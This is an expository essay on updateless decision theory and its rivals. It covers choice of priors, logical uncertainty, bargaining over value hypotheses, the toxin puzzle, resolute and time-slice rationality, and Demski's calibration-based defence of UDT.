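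Before an agent existed, it had no beliefs. It could use its designer's credences, but these are somebody else's and already contain a lot of information about the world. Otherwise, we have to ask what would be rational for a mind that had observed nothing. Some people are comfortable with that question because they accept the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If it is true, an agent that does well on average over all these structures has done well at something real. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse. He also doubts that any practical agent could reason about it, and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete agents here that care about the whole multiverse.

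A more modest choice is the prior the agent had when it was created, or a little later, once it knew the basic facts about its surroundings. Wyeth argues that the agent would still need UDT, even though making all its commitments at that moment might seem simpler, because no real agent could think through every possible commitment at the start. UDT lets it work out a commitment years later and act as though it had made that commitment at the start.

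The starting point could also move forward as the agent gets older. Demski motivates this with a repeated mugging. Omega tosses a coin once, it lands heads, and Omega asks the agent for $100. A week later Omega asks again, explaining that it is using the same toss and will come back every week forever. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week in which she would have paid after heads. Under the prior, each week's payment has an expected value of $4,950, as in Nesov's original, so UDT recommends paying every time. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000, though she has known for almost two years that the coin landed heads.

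Demski describes a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent follows UDT but uses a prior that gradually incorporates her observations. For example, her prior in week t might include only what she had learned by week t/10. She would pay Omega for the first nine weeks and stop in the tenth, when her prior would include the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, she would always pay, because her prior would never include the latest toss.

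In return, she gives up dynamic consistency. At the start, she judges it best to pay forever but foresees that she will stop, so she has a motive to bind herself. Demski answers that UDT may have the same problem, because an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. He does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He also considers keeping UDT as it is and looking for a prior in which links between situations fade with time, so that the lizards eventually stop mattering. Nobody knows whether such a prior can still be broad enough to learn from. His imaginary opponent adds that if the world does contain such links, an agent with this prior is deluded about them. *Coherent care*, which argues for UDT against CDT and EDT, also allows some forms of updating.

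### Tossing a coin with arithmetic

Omega can replace the physical coin with some distant binary digit of π, asking for money if the digit is 1 and offering the prize if it is 0. Such a digit is a logical coin, meaning its value follows from what the agent already knows but she has not calculated it. Dai's UDT treats logical coins like physical ones, so the agent keeps acting on the credence she had before the calculation. Wyeth thinks this greatly strengthens his objection, because an agent may "follow a stupid strategy forever, simply because it at one point was ..."

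The agent's prior is harder to identify in this case. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can carry out every relevant computation. Such an agent would never have been uncertain about the digit. A real agent passes through many states of partial knowledge as she thinks, and the best choice can depend on which state she is in.

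*Two Types of Updatelessness* suggests a mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime. Omega picks a random hundred-digit number. If it is composite, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is prime, Omega gives her $100, but only if she would have paid had it been composite. Paying is the better policy if her credence that the number is prime is above 1/11, or about 9%. Omega then asks her for the $10, which means the number is composite.

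| What she has worked out | Credence that the number is prime | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | Pay |
| How rare primes of this size are | 0.4% | Refuse |
| Also that no prime below a million divides it | 11% | Pay |
| That it is composite | 0% | Refuse |

The recommendation changes three times as the agent learns more. If she stops at the first row, she ignores elementary facts about prime numbers. If she continues to the last, she has updated completely and will never pay. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, its author sees no clear line between being too updateless and not updateless enough.

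The agent also needs a prior about how Omega chooses its statements, as well as about arithmetic. A commenter imagines Omega saying that it would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number were 4, and asking for a dollar because it is not. If Omega deliberately picks false statements, it would never have paid, and the agent should keep her dollar. If it picks statements by a process that is just as likely to produce true ones, paying might be part of a good general policy, even though this statement is absurd.

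Another commenter analyzed an agent that relies on proofs. The agent can find only short proofs, Omega can find medium ones, and settling the coin takes a long one. The agent pays, but for a poor reason: it cannot rule out that the coin has an easier proof than it seems to, so it never works out what would happen if it refused. The commenter thought that any agent too weak to settle the coin would also be too weak to prove that the coin is hard. The post's author replied that an agent with probabilities could guess from experience that the coin is hard, as cryptographers do when they trust that nobody will factor a certain number.

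### Why early mathematical beliefs are close to arbitrary

Logical induction, which researchers at MIRI developed in 2016, is the leading method for assigning such probabilities. It treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that will be worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's credence in the sentence that day. The reasoner also proves a few more theorems each day. The prices satisfy the method's criterion if no trader who uses a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For instance, a reasoner who meets the criterion will come to give a credence of about 10% to the claim that a particular far-off decimal digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict the digit.

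A bookmaker can profit from an agent just by having done more mathematics, so Demski and colleagues ask only that the agent's credences be hard to exploit, not impossible.

The criterion restricts prices only in the long run. A market could price "2 + 2 = 5" at 90 cents for the first thousand days and still satisfy it, since anyone who sold the share on those days would make only a finite profit. An updateful agent can tolerate this because its bad prices eventually disappear. But UDT recommends acting on early beliefs, and Demski and colleagues call the judgements of such an agent's first state "basically arbitrary".

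*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise. The agent runs the logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the better beliefs it gets from running the inductor longer. The agent can then pay Omega on a hard logical coin and still use later calculations where they help. But if it runs the inductor too briefly before choosing, it may choose a terrible policy, and if it runs the inductor too long, it will already know how the coin landed. The paper's author does not expect the compromise to give the kind of insight a real solution would.

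Other attempts had more technical problems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that its agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, when it should have been updateless about the results of computations. Martín Soto and Demski tried adding further conditions to logical induction. One difficulty is that a logically updateless policy must specify an action for every belief state the agent might reach by thinking. At any time, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is much longer than any sentence it has priced. The agent therefore has no credence about which belief state it will reach.

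Their extra conditions extend the agent's credences to these long sentences. One, which Soto proposed, requires an agent that is confident of a general claim to be about as confident of each instance, however long. With these conditions, Demski and colleagues could define a version of UDT for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, but they say it is "not a very good one". They want an agent that acts as though it had updated on a calculation whenever that benefits it, but they do not yet know how to achieve this.

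The difficulty is worse in mixed-upside problems than in all-upside ones. A mathematical example of an all-upside problem is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is much weaker than the agent. The predictor knows roughly how the agent reasons, and the agent can calculate the predictor's forecast before she chooses. If she would treat the calculated forecast as settled, she would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. If she would take only the opaque box whatever the calculation shows, she gets the million. She can see that the second policy is better without having a credence about the forecast, so it does no harm if her early credences were arbitrary.

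The mugging with the hundred-digit number is a gamble, and whether to take it depends on those credences. *Two Types of Updatelessness* therefore suggests finding a method that handles the first kind of problem perfectly and accepting something weaker for the second. A commenter objected that an agent facing a mugging tomorrow would rewrite itself today to pay, so studying theories that do not recommend paying is a waste of time. The author answered that it may be impossible to combine reflective consistency with uncertainty about mathematics and that, if so, researchers would have to ask why they wanted reflective consistency.

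### Puppies, rainbows and a bargain

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also considers what prior people should give to an AI whose utility function is exactly right. The obvious answer is their own prior, but nobody can write theirs down, so the AI would have to learn it by studying people and then act on what it learned. It would then be updating on at least the question of which prior is correct.

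His *Geometric UDT* (2025) develops this into a proposal, using an example. The designers of a superintelligent machine have narrowed human values down to two possibilities that they think are equally likely. In rainbow world, people value rainbows, and filling the universe with them is worth 100. In puppy world, people value puppies, which are harder to make, so filling the universe with them is worth 90. The machine will know which world it is in within three seconds of starting up.

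The best policy depends on whether the values reach across worlds. In the first version of the example, people in puppy world care only about puppies in puppy world. In the second, they care just as much about what the machine would have made in rainbow world, and people in rainbow world care in the same way about puppy world. This is less strange than it sounds. Someone in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world and want the simulation to contain puppies too. Demski calls hypotheses with such values "nosy neighbors". The expected utilities are:

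| Policy | Values stay within one world | Values reach across worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value in each world | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite in each world | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, UDT recommends finding out what people value and making it. In the second, always making rainbows is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 + 100, which averages 100 and beats 95. UDT therefore recommends making rainbows even if the machine can see that it is among people who value only puppies.

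Demski thinks human values may really reach across worlds, which is a reason not to give zero probability to hypotheses that do. He proposes choosing the policy as though the hypotheses were parties to a bargain, with whatever an updateful agent would do as their fallback. The agent picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

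In the example, the fallback is to make what people value in each world, which is worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows would be worth 200 and 0, so the bargain rules it out because it is worth 90 less than the fallback under the puppy hypothesis. No other policy does better than the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, even if the machine can divide each world between puppies and rainbows. The bargain therefore stays at the fallback, and the machine learns what people value after all.

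A small change to the example makes trade possible. Suppose rainbows are three times as easy to make in puppy world, so filling it with them is worth 300 under the rainbow hypothesis. Suppose also that half-filling a world is worth half as much as filling it.

| Policy | Worth if people value rainbows | Worth if people value puppies | Average by the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback | 100 | 90 | 95 |
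| Always make rainbows (UDT) | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Nash bargain | 200 | 120 | 160 |

Under the bargain, the machine fills rainbow world with puppies, and fills two thirds of puppy world with rainbows and one third with puppies. Both hypotheses do better than under the fallback. An agent with a credence of 3/13 in the rainbow hypothesis could choose the same policy by maximising expected utility. Demski describes his general proposal in the same way, as following UDT with a "fair" prior that comes out of the bargain rather than the "honest" prior that represents the agent's beliefs.

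In the discussion, a commenter objects that always making rainbows was the right answer. If what people value under each hypothesis doesn't depend on which world is actual, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in, and should make whichever takes fewer resources. Demski replies that this would be right if an even mixture of puppies and rainbows accurately described what people want, but he has in mind people who have one true set of values and don't know which it is. For the puppy-lovers among them, a universe of rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe. He adds that the bargain is better according to people's true values, whatever those turn out to be.

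That last claim is true only in comparison with the fallback. In the original example, if people's true values are rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the bargain is worth only 100. The bargain protects against the worst case but lowers expected utility by 5 under the honest prior, so a maximiser of expected utility has no reason to accept it. Demski concedes in a draft reply that he may have seen the commenter's point. His proposal needs another reason to avoid ruin under each hypothesis.

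The proposal also breaks down when two hypotheses have opposite values. If a third hypothesis says people hate rainbows exactly as much as the first says they love them, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The product of the gains can't rise above zero without making some hypothesis worse off, so the rule is indifferent between the fallback and a policy that helps all the other hypotheses. Demski says that if every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which will often happen with machine learning, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. He suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true one. Another commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule must also exclude policies that harm both sides.

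Bargaining can also undo the result that first made UDT attractive, which is that the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, the one under which the agent is asked to pay loses $10 and gains nothing, so it will not agree to paying. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* acknowledges this and hopes that paying might form part of some larger deal. If the fair coin is instead a single hypothesis, a policy of paying has positive expected value under it. The recommendation therefore depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses, although weighting each hypothesis by its probability reduces this dependence.

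### When a new possibility comes to mind

An agent's prior may also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent who becomes aware of a possibility only after she has chosen her policy. She can't condition on the discovery, because her prior gave the new possibility no probability.

They use a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, who moves first. A normal predictor foresees how Alice would respond and acts in his own interest. Alice gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. If she would drive straight whatever he did, a normal predictor would swerve, so her best policy against him is never to swerve. But Alice doesn't consider that the predictor might be crazy and drive straight at her regardless until she sees him coming.

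A closed-minded agent sticks to her policy and risks a crash. An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have started with if she had thought of this possibility, then follows the policy that would have been best by that prior. If she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability c, never swerving is worth −10c and swerving now is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above 0.1. With an even split between the two kinds of predictor, never swerving would be worth −5.

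This is still a form of updatelessness. Seeing the predictor drive towards her is strong evidence that he is crazy, but Alice doesn't use it as evidence, only as a reason to add a missing hypothesis to her prior. She therefore no longer has to act on a mistaken prior forever, at least when the mistake was leaving out a hypothesis.

The remedy makes Alice easier to exploit. A normal predictor who knows that she is open-minded can drive straight at her so that she considers the possibility of a crazy driver and swerves. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a rule that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable in this way, but an agent who follows that rule crashes into predictors who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid exploitation and always be best by the revised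 prior, and they prefer the open-minded rule, although it is sometimes exploitable.

They leave open how Alice should choose c. Under one popular principle, her credences in the old possibilities should keep the same proportions to each other, but this doesn't determine how much credence the new one gets. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter who helped develop the idea says that an agent might also revise her prior after reflecting on how to set priors. That could help with the lizards, whom Alice had thought of from the start but perhaps gave too much weight. It would also make her harder to predict, and Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may want to stop revising her prior if other agents find a fixed policy easier to simulate.

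### Committing from present knowledge

Wyeth prefers a remedy outside UDT. An agent could start with EDT and use everything it now knows to choose a policy for the future, rewriting itself to follow that policy if necessary. It would not need to reconstruct what it would once have believed. LessWrong users call the resulting agent "Son of EDT". It takes one box in any version of Newcomb's problem it has foreseen, and pays in a counterfactual mugging if it committed to paying before learning how the coin landed.

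This makes logical coins easier to handle. The agent commits based on the mathematics it has done so far, and it may need to do a lot before it sees any reason to commit. It will therefore rarely be as ignorant as the agent in the first row of the table about prime numbers. But its choice still depends on when it first considered such offers. It will refuse if it had already proved the number composite by then.

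Son of EDT also gives up the money in some cases where UDT would win it. In Nesov's original mugging, the agent hears about Omega only after the toss, so Son of EDT refuses to pay unless an earlier, more general commitment covers the case. Wyeth expects such differences mainly around the time of the agent's creation, and thinks it reasonable to require success only in problems the agent could anticipate.

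One drawback is that nobody can predict what Son of EDT will look like. An EDT agent would not choose to keep using EDT, so it may rewrite itself many times and end up with a policy that is hard to describe. Wyeth suspects that one could still analyse its behaviour in the problems that matter most. He is more worried about an agent that can edit itself from the moment it exists, when it knows almost nothing. Such an agent might make permanent commitments based on its first beliefs, as a UDT agent would. To prevent this, its makers would have to restrict its early self-modification, be able to undo it, or find a carefully chosen prior, which UDT also needs but lacks.

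## Whether consistency should bind a choice at all

Son of EDT keeps its commitments because it has rewritten itself and can no longer do anything else, but a person can usually break hers. If she would gain today by dropping a plan she made yesterday, some philosophers think the plan still gives her a reason to carry on, while others think only her present beliefs and desires count.

### The toxin puzzle

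*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which an agent gains from intending to do something but not from doing it. An eccentric billionaire shows her a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts will check whether she has that intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will reach her account hours before she would drink it, and she is free to change her mind.

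She cannot get the million by planning to pour the toxin away after she collects it, because then she does not intend to drink it, and the scanner will detect that. The contract also forbids her to hire a hypnotist, arrange to forget the terms, or pay a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink.

Kavka concludes that forming the intention is impossible for her, or at least extremely difficult:

1. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act.
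2. Tomorrow afternoon, drinking cannot affect the payment, so she will have no reason to drink and a strong reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
4. So she cannot intend tonight to drink, although she has a million reasons to want the intention.

He compares intentions with beliefs. Nobody can believe something just because a billionaire offers money for believing it, since beliefs depend on evidence. Intentions similarly depend on reasons for acting.

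Suppose that the day of illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000. The three ways of choosing distinguished earlier then have different results. (The naive chooser is also called myopic.)

| | Tonight | Tomorrow afternoon | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | Plans to drink, because that plan looks best | Reconsiders and pours the toxin away | $1,000,000 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would not drink, so cannot intend to | Does not drink | $0 |
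| Resolute | Plans to drink | Drinks | $990,000 |

The myopic chooser ends up richest, which is awkward for anyone who judges ways of choosing purely by their results. However, she does so only because at midnight she sincerely but wrongly expects to drink. An agent who knew her own habits could not expect this. Among agents who can predict their own behaviour, the resolute one does best.

### In defence of resolute choice

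Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He relied on the argument from avoidable loss, since a resolute chooser never has to give anything up to bind herself. He therefore rejected the principle he called separability, that an agent should choose at each point as she would if her decision problem began there. In the toxin puzzle, he can point out that resoluteness benefits the later self as well as the earlier one, because the later self would rather be ill with a million dollars than healthy without it.

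David Gauthier proposed a more specific test in the 1990s, under which an agent should carry out her plan if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. In the toxin puzzle, she should drink, because drinking leaves her with the equivalent of $990,000 and without the plan she would have had nothing. Parfit's hitchhiker should pay her driver, because without her plan to pay she would have died. But someone whose threat of mutual ruin has failed to deter an enemy should not carry it out, because doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made the threat.

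Gauthier's test does not support everything that UDT recommends. Suppose that before the coin lands, an agent resolves to pay in a counterfactual mugging. After heads, paying leaves her $10 poorer than if she had never made the resolution, so by Gauthier's test she should keep her money. The test depends only on how the plan has worked out in her actual circumstances, whereas UDT's recommendation also depends on the prize she would have won on tails.

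A critic can object that the test compares following through with never having adopted the plan, which is not one of the agent's options tomorrow afternoon. She can drink or not drink, and she has the million either way. Michael Bratman, who thinks plans deserve some stability, suggested asking instead whether she would later regret having followed through. On his view, a rational agent can stick to her diet, because people are usually glad later that they resisted a second dessert, but she would not drink the toxin, since she would wish afterwards that she hadn't.

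### Making the decision a cause

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify drinking the toxin and taking one box without giving up CDT. He had favoured taking two boxes since 1976, but came to think that two-boxers' complaint that irrationality is rewarded sounded "self-pitying".

Spohn starts from the graph a causal decision theorist draws for Newcomb's problem, which has arrows from the act and the prediction to the payoff, but none from the act to the prediction. He notices that the graph leaves out the decision itself, meaning the combination of beliefs, desires and intention that produces the act. Once he adds the decision, he can ask what it causes besides the act.

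In the toxin puzzle, the scanner responds to the agent's state at midnight, so if she has already decided to drink by then, her decision causes both the payment and the drinking. Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem can have the same structure, with the decision causing both the act and the prediction. On this model, deciding on one box makes the million much more likely without any backward causation, so CDT recommends it.

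Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph, in which an earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction. His version of the tickle defence led him to take both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision is itself the common cause. Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he thinks someone who wants to smoke should smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some separate route, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

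One problem is that in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent starts to deliberate only after the prediction. Spohn replies that she may discover, by deliberating, that she was committed to one box all along. People believe that there are no polar bears in Africa even if they have never considered the question, and perhaps they can be committed to a choice in the same way. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The account gives no reason to take one box to an agent who was undecided when the predictor made its forecast. It also seems to cover fewer cases than FDT. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, neither player's decision causes the other's, so Spohn's graph would give them no reason to cooperate.

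His account of what it means to have decided raises another problem. On this account, an agent who has decided refuses to reconsider, so if she expects to decide again tomorrow, she hasn't decided tonight. That explains how a resolute agent could win the toxin money, but not why it would be rational for her to refuse to reconsider. If she does reconsider tomorrow afternoon, her new decision can't affect tonight's scan, so CDT recommends pouring the toxin away.

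### Why yesterday's plan might not matter

Brian Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons* (2015), and Sarah Moss defend time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for someone to believe or do at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. Hedden adds that her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes matter in the same way as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

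Hedden supports this with puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys someone's body and builds two exact duplicates. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original person. Hedden thinks what a duplicate should believe depends on what is in its mind, so we don't have to settle the identity question first.

On this view, the agent should not drink the toxin. Her intention from last night could matter if it were evidence of something she has forgotten, or if she would now feel ashamed of changing her mind. Otherwise it gives her no more reason to drink than a stranger's intention would.

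Defenders of consistency point to the losses people suffer when their choices at different times conflict. Hedden replies that nobody faces a choice between whole sequences of acts, because at any moment a person can only decide what to do then. Two rational people can both defect in a prisoner's dilemma and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Their joint loss doesn't prove that either was irrational, and Hedden sees no reason to judge a person's Monday and Tuesday selves differently from those two people.

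A time-slice theorist therefore rejects both dynamic consistency as a requirement and conditioning as a rule for moving from old credences to new ones. Hedden replaces conditioning with the rule that a person's credences should be those the rational prior assigns given all the evidence she has now.

This view undermines the idea that we owe something to our past selves, but it does not refute UDT. UDT's formula includes a prior but no promise or earlier decision. If a person can have a prior now, as a way of weighing possibilities, then acting on it need not involve loyalty to the past. Hedden's own replacement for conditioning also uses a prior. A time-slice theorist who wants to refuse Omega must argue separately that choices should depend on her present credences, which make it certain that the coin landed heads.

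### Plans that are rational to choose but not to carry out

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, asks whether any plan that is rational to choose must also be rational to carry out. He considers agents whose basic desires stay the same and who learn nothing relevant about the world between one choice and the next. The version of CDT he finds attractive lets an agent choose an option only if it is ratifiable. If several options are ratifiable, she should choose the one that would be best given that she chose it.

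In his main example, adapted from Ahmed, the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor expected the agent to take only that box. She can take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin, but not how it will land. Before opening the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction matched the number of boxes she took. A bet on a match wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on a mismatch wins $75 or loses $25.

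| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet on a match | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a mismatch | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on a match | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on a mismatch | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on a match | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss the coin, bet on a mismatch | $125 on average | $25 on average |

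If she has to choose a whole plan at once, the only ratifiable plan is to toss the coin and bet on a mismatch. For example, if she decided to take one box and bet on a match, she would be sure that the predictor expected one box. She would then gain another $50 by taking two boxes and betting on a mismatch. The ratifiable plan is worth $75 on average, because tossing the coin gives the opaque box only an even chance of being full.

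If she makes the choices one at a time, she can take one box, expecting to bet on a match later, and be sure of $125. So she does better without the power to bind herself, and should not use it if she has it. Schwarz explains that the predictor gives better options to people who decide step by step. Whatever the opaque box contains, the ratifiable plan does at least as well as taking one box and betting on a match, but an agent who can choose a whole plan is less likely to face a full box.

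A plan can also stop being rational halfway through. Suppose an agent can press each of two buttons in turn or leave it alone, and is certain that a predictor has foreseen what she will do. If it foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. Pressing both is the only ratifiable plan. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer get the $15, so leaving the second alone also becomes ratifiable. She abandons her plan because this gets her $12 instead of $10.

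Schwarz proves that this cannot happen under a more permissive version of CDT, which allows an agent to choose any ratifiable option. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow responded with a case that is also a problem for the permissive version. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B and C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next, with A following C. A reliable predictor has predicted which box she will end up with. It has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put an invoice for $100 in the remaining one.

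Suppose she is holding A and has credence x that she will keep it. Keeping it is worth −$100 × (1 − x), and swapping it for B is worth $100 × x − $60. Swapping is better by $40 whatever x is, so under CDT she pays $60 and receives an empty box. But picking the other box at the start dominates any plan to swap. Schwarz replied that no plan to keep a particular box is ratifiable, so she cannot rationally settle on one. He still found the case worrying if the predictor can foresee how her indecision will end.

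EDT and UDT avoid these conflicts by valuing each plan together with its associated prediction. They recommend taking one box and betting on a match for $125, pressing only the first button for $12, and keeping whichever box was picked in Gallow's case. A causal decision theorist can say, as she does in Newcomb's problem, that people who follow EDT or UDT merely had better options. But she can no longer assume that the ability to bind herself would always help.

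### Separate answers for acts, policies and agents

Several writers think the two sides are answering different questions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for choosing them. In chess, a player wins by giving checkmate, but she plays better if she also follows rules such as not bringing her queen out early. Similarly, he says, a theory of rational choice can evaluate acts, characters and rules separately.

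Under MacAskill's proposal, global CDT, the right act, character or rule is the one with the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is right to be a cooperative person. A cooperative person might be rewarded if others can recognise her character or will play with her again. MacAskill sees no contradiction here, because the act and the character are different things.

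Global CDT would imply that the best intention to have tonight is to drink the toxin and that the best act tomorrow is not to drink it. Kavka had already noticed that reasons for intending and reasons for acting can conflict in this way, but he thought that something must then be given up. An agent who accepts both conclusions tonight knows she will not drink, so she cannot form the intention that global CDT recommends, and therefore cannot follow both conclusions, though both may be correct.

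Wyeth distinguishes three kinds of theory in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*. Action theory, which he first called decision theory, looks for the best act and treats the chooser as separate from the rest of the world. He places CDT here. Policy theory looks for the best policy when other parts of the world may respond to the policy itself, as Newcomb's predictor does. He places FDT and some versions of EDT here. Agent theory looks for the best thing to build. The paper's sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, explains that agent theory also considers practical limits such as computing power.

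Each question assumes less than the one before and is harder to answer. Wyeth points out that the best thing to build need not be intelligent, since it might be a boat if a flood is coming. He thinks it is silly to argue about whether CDT or EDT is better without specifying the question. In Newcomb's problem, he would take one box because he might be the predictor's simulation, and both if he knew he was not. But he would design an agent to take one box if it were going to face many such predictors.

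Another way to reconcile the theories is to treat updateless advice as advice about loyalty. On this view, CDT or EDT determines which act is rational, and UDT determines which act an agent would have committed herself to beforehand. She may then choose to be loyal to her past self even when this leaves her worse off. This makes the hitchhiker's payment easier to understand, since people do value keeping their word. But in many of the disputed cases she never gave her word, because she had never thought about predictors. Kavka allowed that an unusual person who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself might win the toxin money by making one. As with the proud blackmail victim, her choice doesn't show what someone without that pride should do.

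### Putting a procedure into a problem

Demski argues in *Coherent care* (2026) that UDT and its rivals really do disagree. He builds on an idea from his reply to MacAskill, that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to face it. He uses three definitions:

- A decision-point is an agent's beliefs and desires at some moment, together with the acts available to her.
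- A decision procedure is a function that assigns an act to each decision-point.
- A decision problem is a function that assigns a world to each decision procedure, possibly with some element of chance. The world includes everything that happens and how much utility results.

The resulting world depends only on what the procedure would choose, possibly at several decision-points, and not on the procedure's code. This makes every decision problem fair in roughly the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted.

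Transparent Newcomb fits the definition. Omega checks what the agent's procedure would choose on seeing a full box, then fills the real box or leaves it empty accordingly. One can calculate the result for any procedure.

The smoking lesion problem doesn't fit as well. Yudkowsky and Soares noticed that the correlation between smoking and the lesion disappears if everyone follows EDT. It also disappears if everyone follows CDT, because then everyone smokes. A CDT agent who believes the statistics therefore believes in a correlation that wouldn't exist if everyone followed her procedure. Demski thinks it unfair to give a procedure a false description of its situation and then criticise its choice.

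### Two kinds of calibration

To make this precise, he requires an agent's beliefs to be calibrated, meaning that they match the probabilities that result from applying her procedure to the problem. He offers two versions of this requirement.

Observation calibration requires an agent's credences to equal the true probabilities given what she observes, except for observations with probability zero. Transparent Newcomb meets this requirement. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent who would take both boxes finds the large one full 1% of the time, and she is then right to believe that it is full. If the predictor is perfect, she never sees a full box. The requirement still allows the predictor to ask what she would do if she saw one, because that observation has probability zero.

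Subjective-state calibration covers every occasion on which the agent has a given set of beliefs, including those that Omega only imagines. The simple version of transparent Newcomb fails this test because when Omega imagines a two-boxer who is certain that the large box is full, the real box is nearly always empty. To fix this, Omega must imagine someone who knows only that the box looks full and that she may be imaginary. An updateful agent can then take that possibility into account. But we must decide how to count imagined and real occurrences of the same beliefs, which raises the same difficulty as counting Sleeping Beauty's wakings. Demski considers this a disadvantage.

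EDT creates a problem for observation calibration. If an agent is certain to smoke, her calibrated credence that she will refrain is zero, and EDT cannot assign a value to refraining. Demski prefers to solve this by supposing that her hand occasionally trembles, which gives every available action a small chance of happening. If the tremble is unrelated to the lesion, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the lesion, and EDT also recommends smoking.

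Either requirement rules out the myopic chooser's success in the toxin puzzle, because at midnight she is sure that she will drink the toxin, and she never does. If the scanner works by finding out what an agent's decision procedure would do tomorrow, a calibrated agent gets the money only if she will drink.

### Whether this supports UDT

Demski's argument for UDT can be set out as follows:

1. A test of a decision procedure should give it calibrated beliefs.
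2. Observation calibration is the better requirement, because it allows more problems.
3. The best procedure for a problem is the one with the highest average utility in it.
4. UDT recommends the policy with the highest average utility.
5. So UDT gives the right answer in transparent Newcomb and in counterfactual mugging, and is not just answering a different question.

David Lewis resisted something like step 1. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge might never face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted a theory that could also advise people who don't fully know their own minds. Demski thinks Lewis was considering how to advise someone, whereas a designer has no reason to build in a flaw. He concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and that a better theory would examine how they learn. Step 1 seems reasonable for comparing designs,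 but it leaves open how to advise the people Lewis had in mind.

Step 2 is tentative. Demski can translate essentially every problem that meets subjective-state calibration into one that meets observation calibration. Translating in the other direction seems to require limits on what predictors can do, though he could imagine changing his mind. If the two requirements allow the same problems, generality is no longer a reason to prefer the one that suits UDT.

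A time-slice theorist would object most strongly to step 3. She can accept the definition of a decision problem, work out which procedure has the best average, and agree that an engineer should build it. But an agent who sees a full box is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and it is not obvious that she should care how her procedure does on average across worlds she knows are not actual. Causal decision theorists have long accepted that one-boxers do better on average, so a definition that compares procedures by their averages will not persuade them. The Bomb case also satisfies observation calibration, and critics can make the same objection there.

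### Parts of one agent

Demski's other argument, which does not rely on averages, starts from agents found in nature, whose many parts serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Demski thinks a single agent's decisions should fit together in a similar way, so good advice should not set them against each other. This is his main reason for rejecting separate answers for acts and policies.

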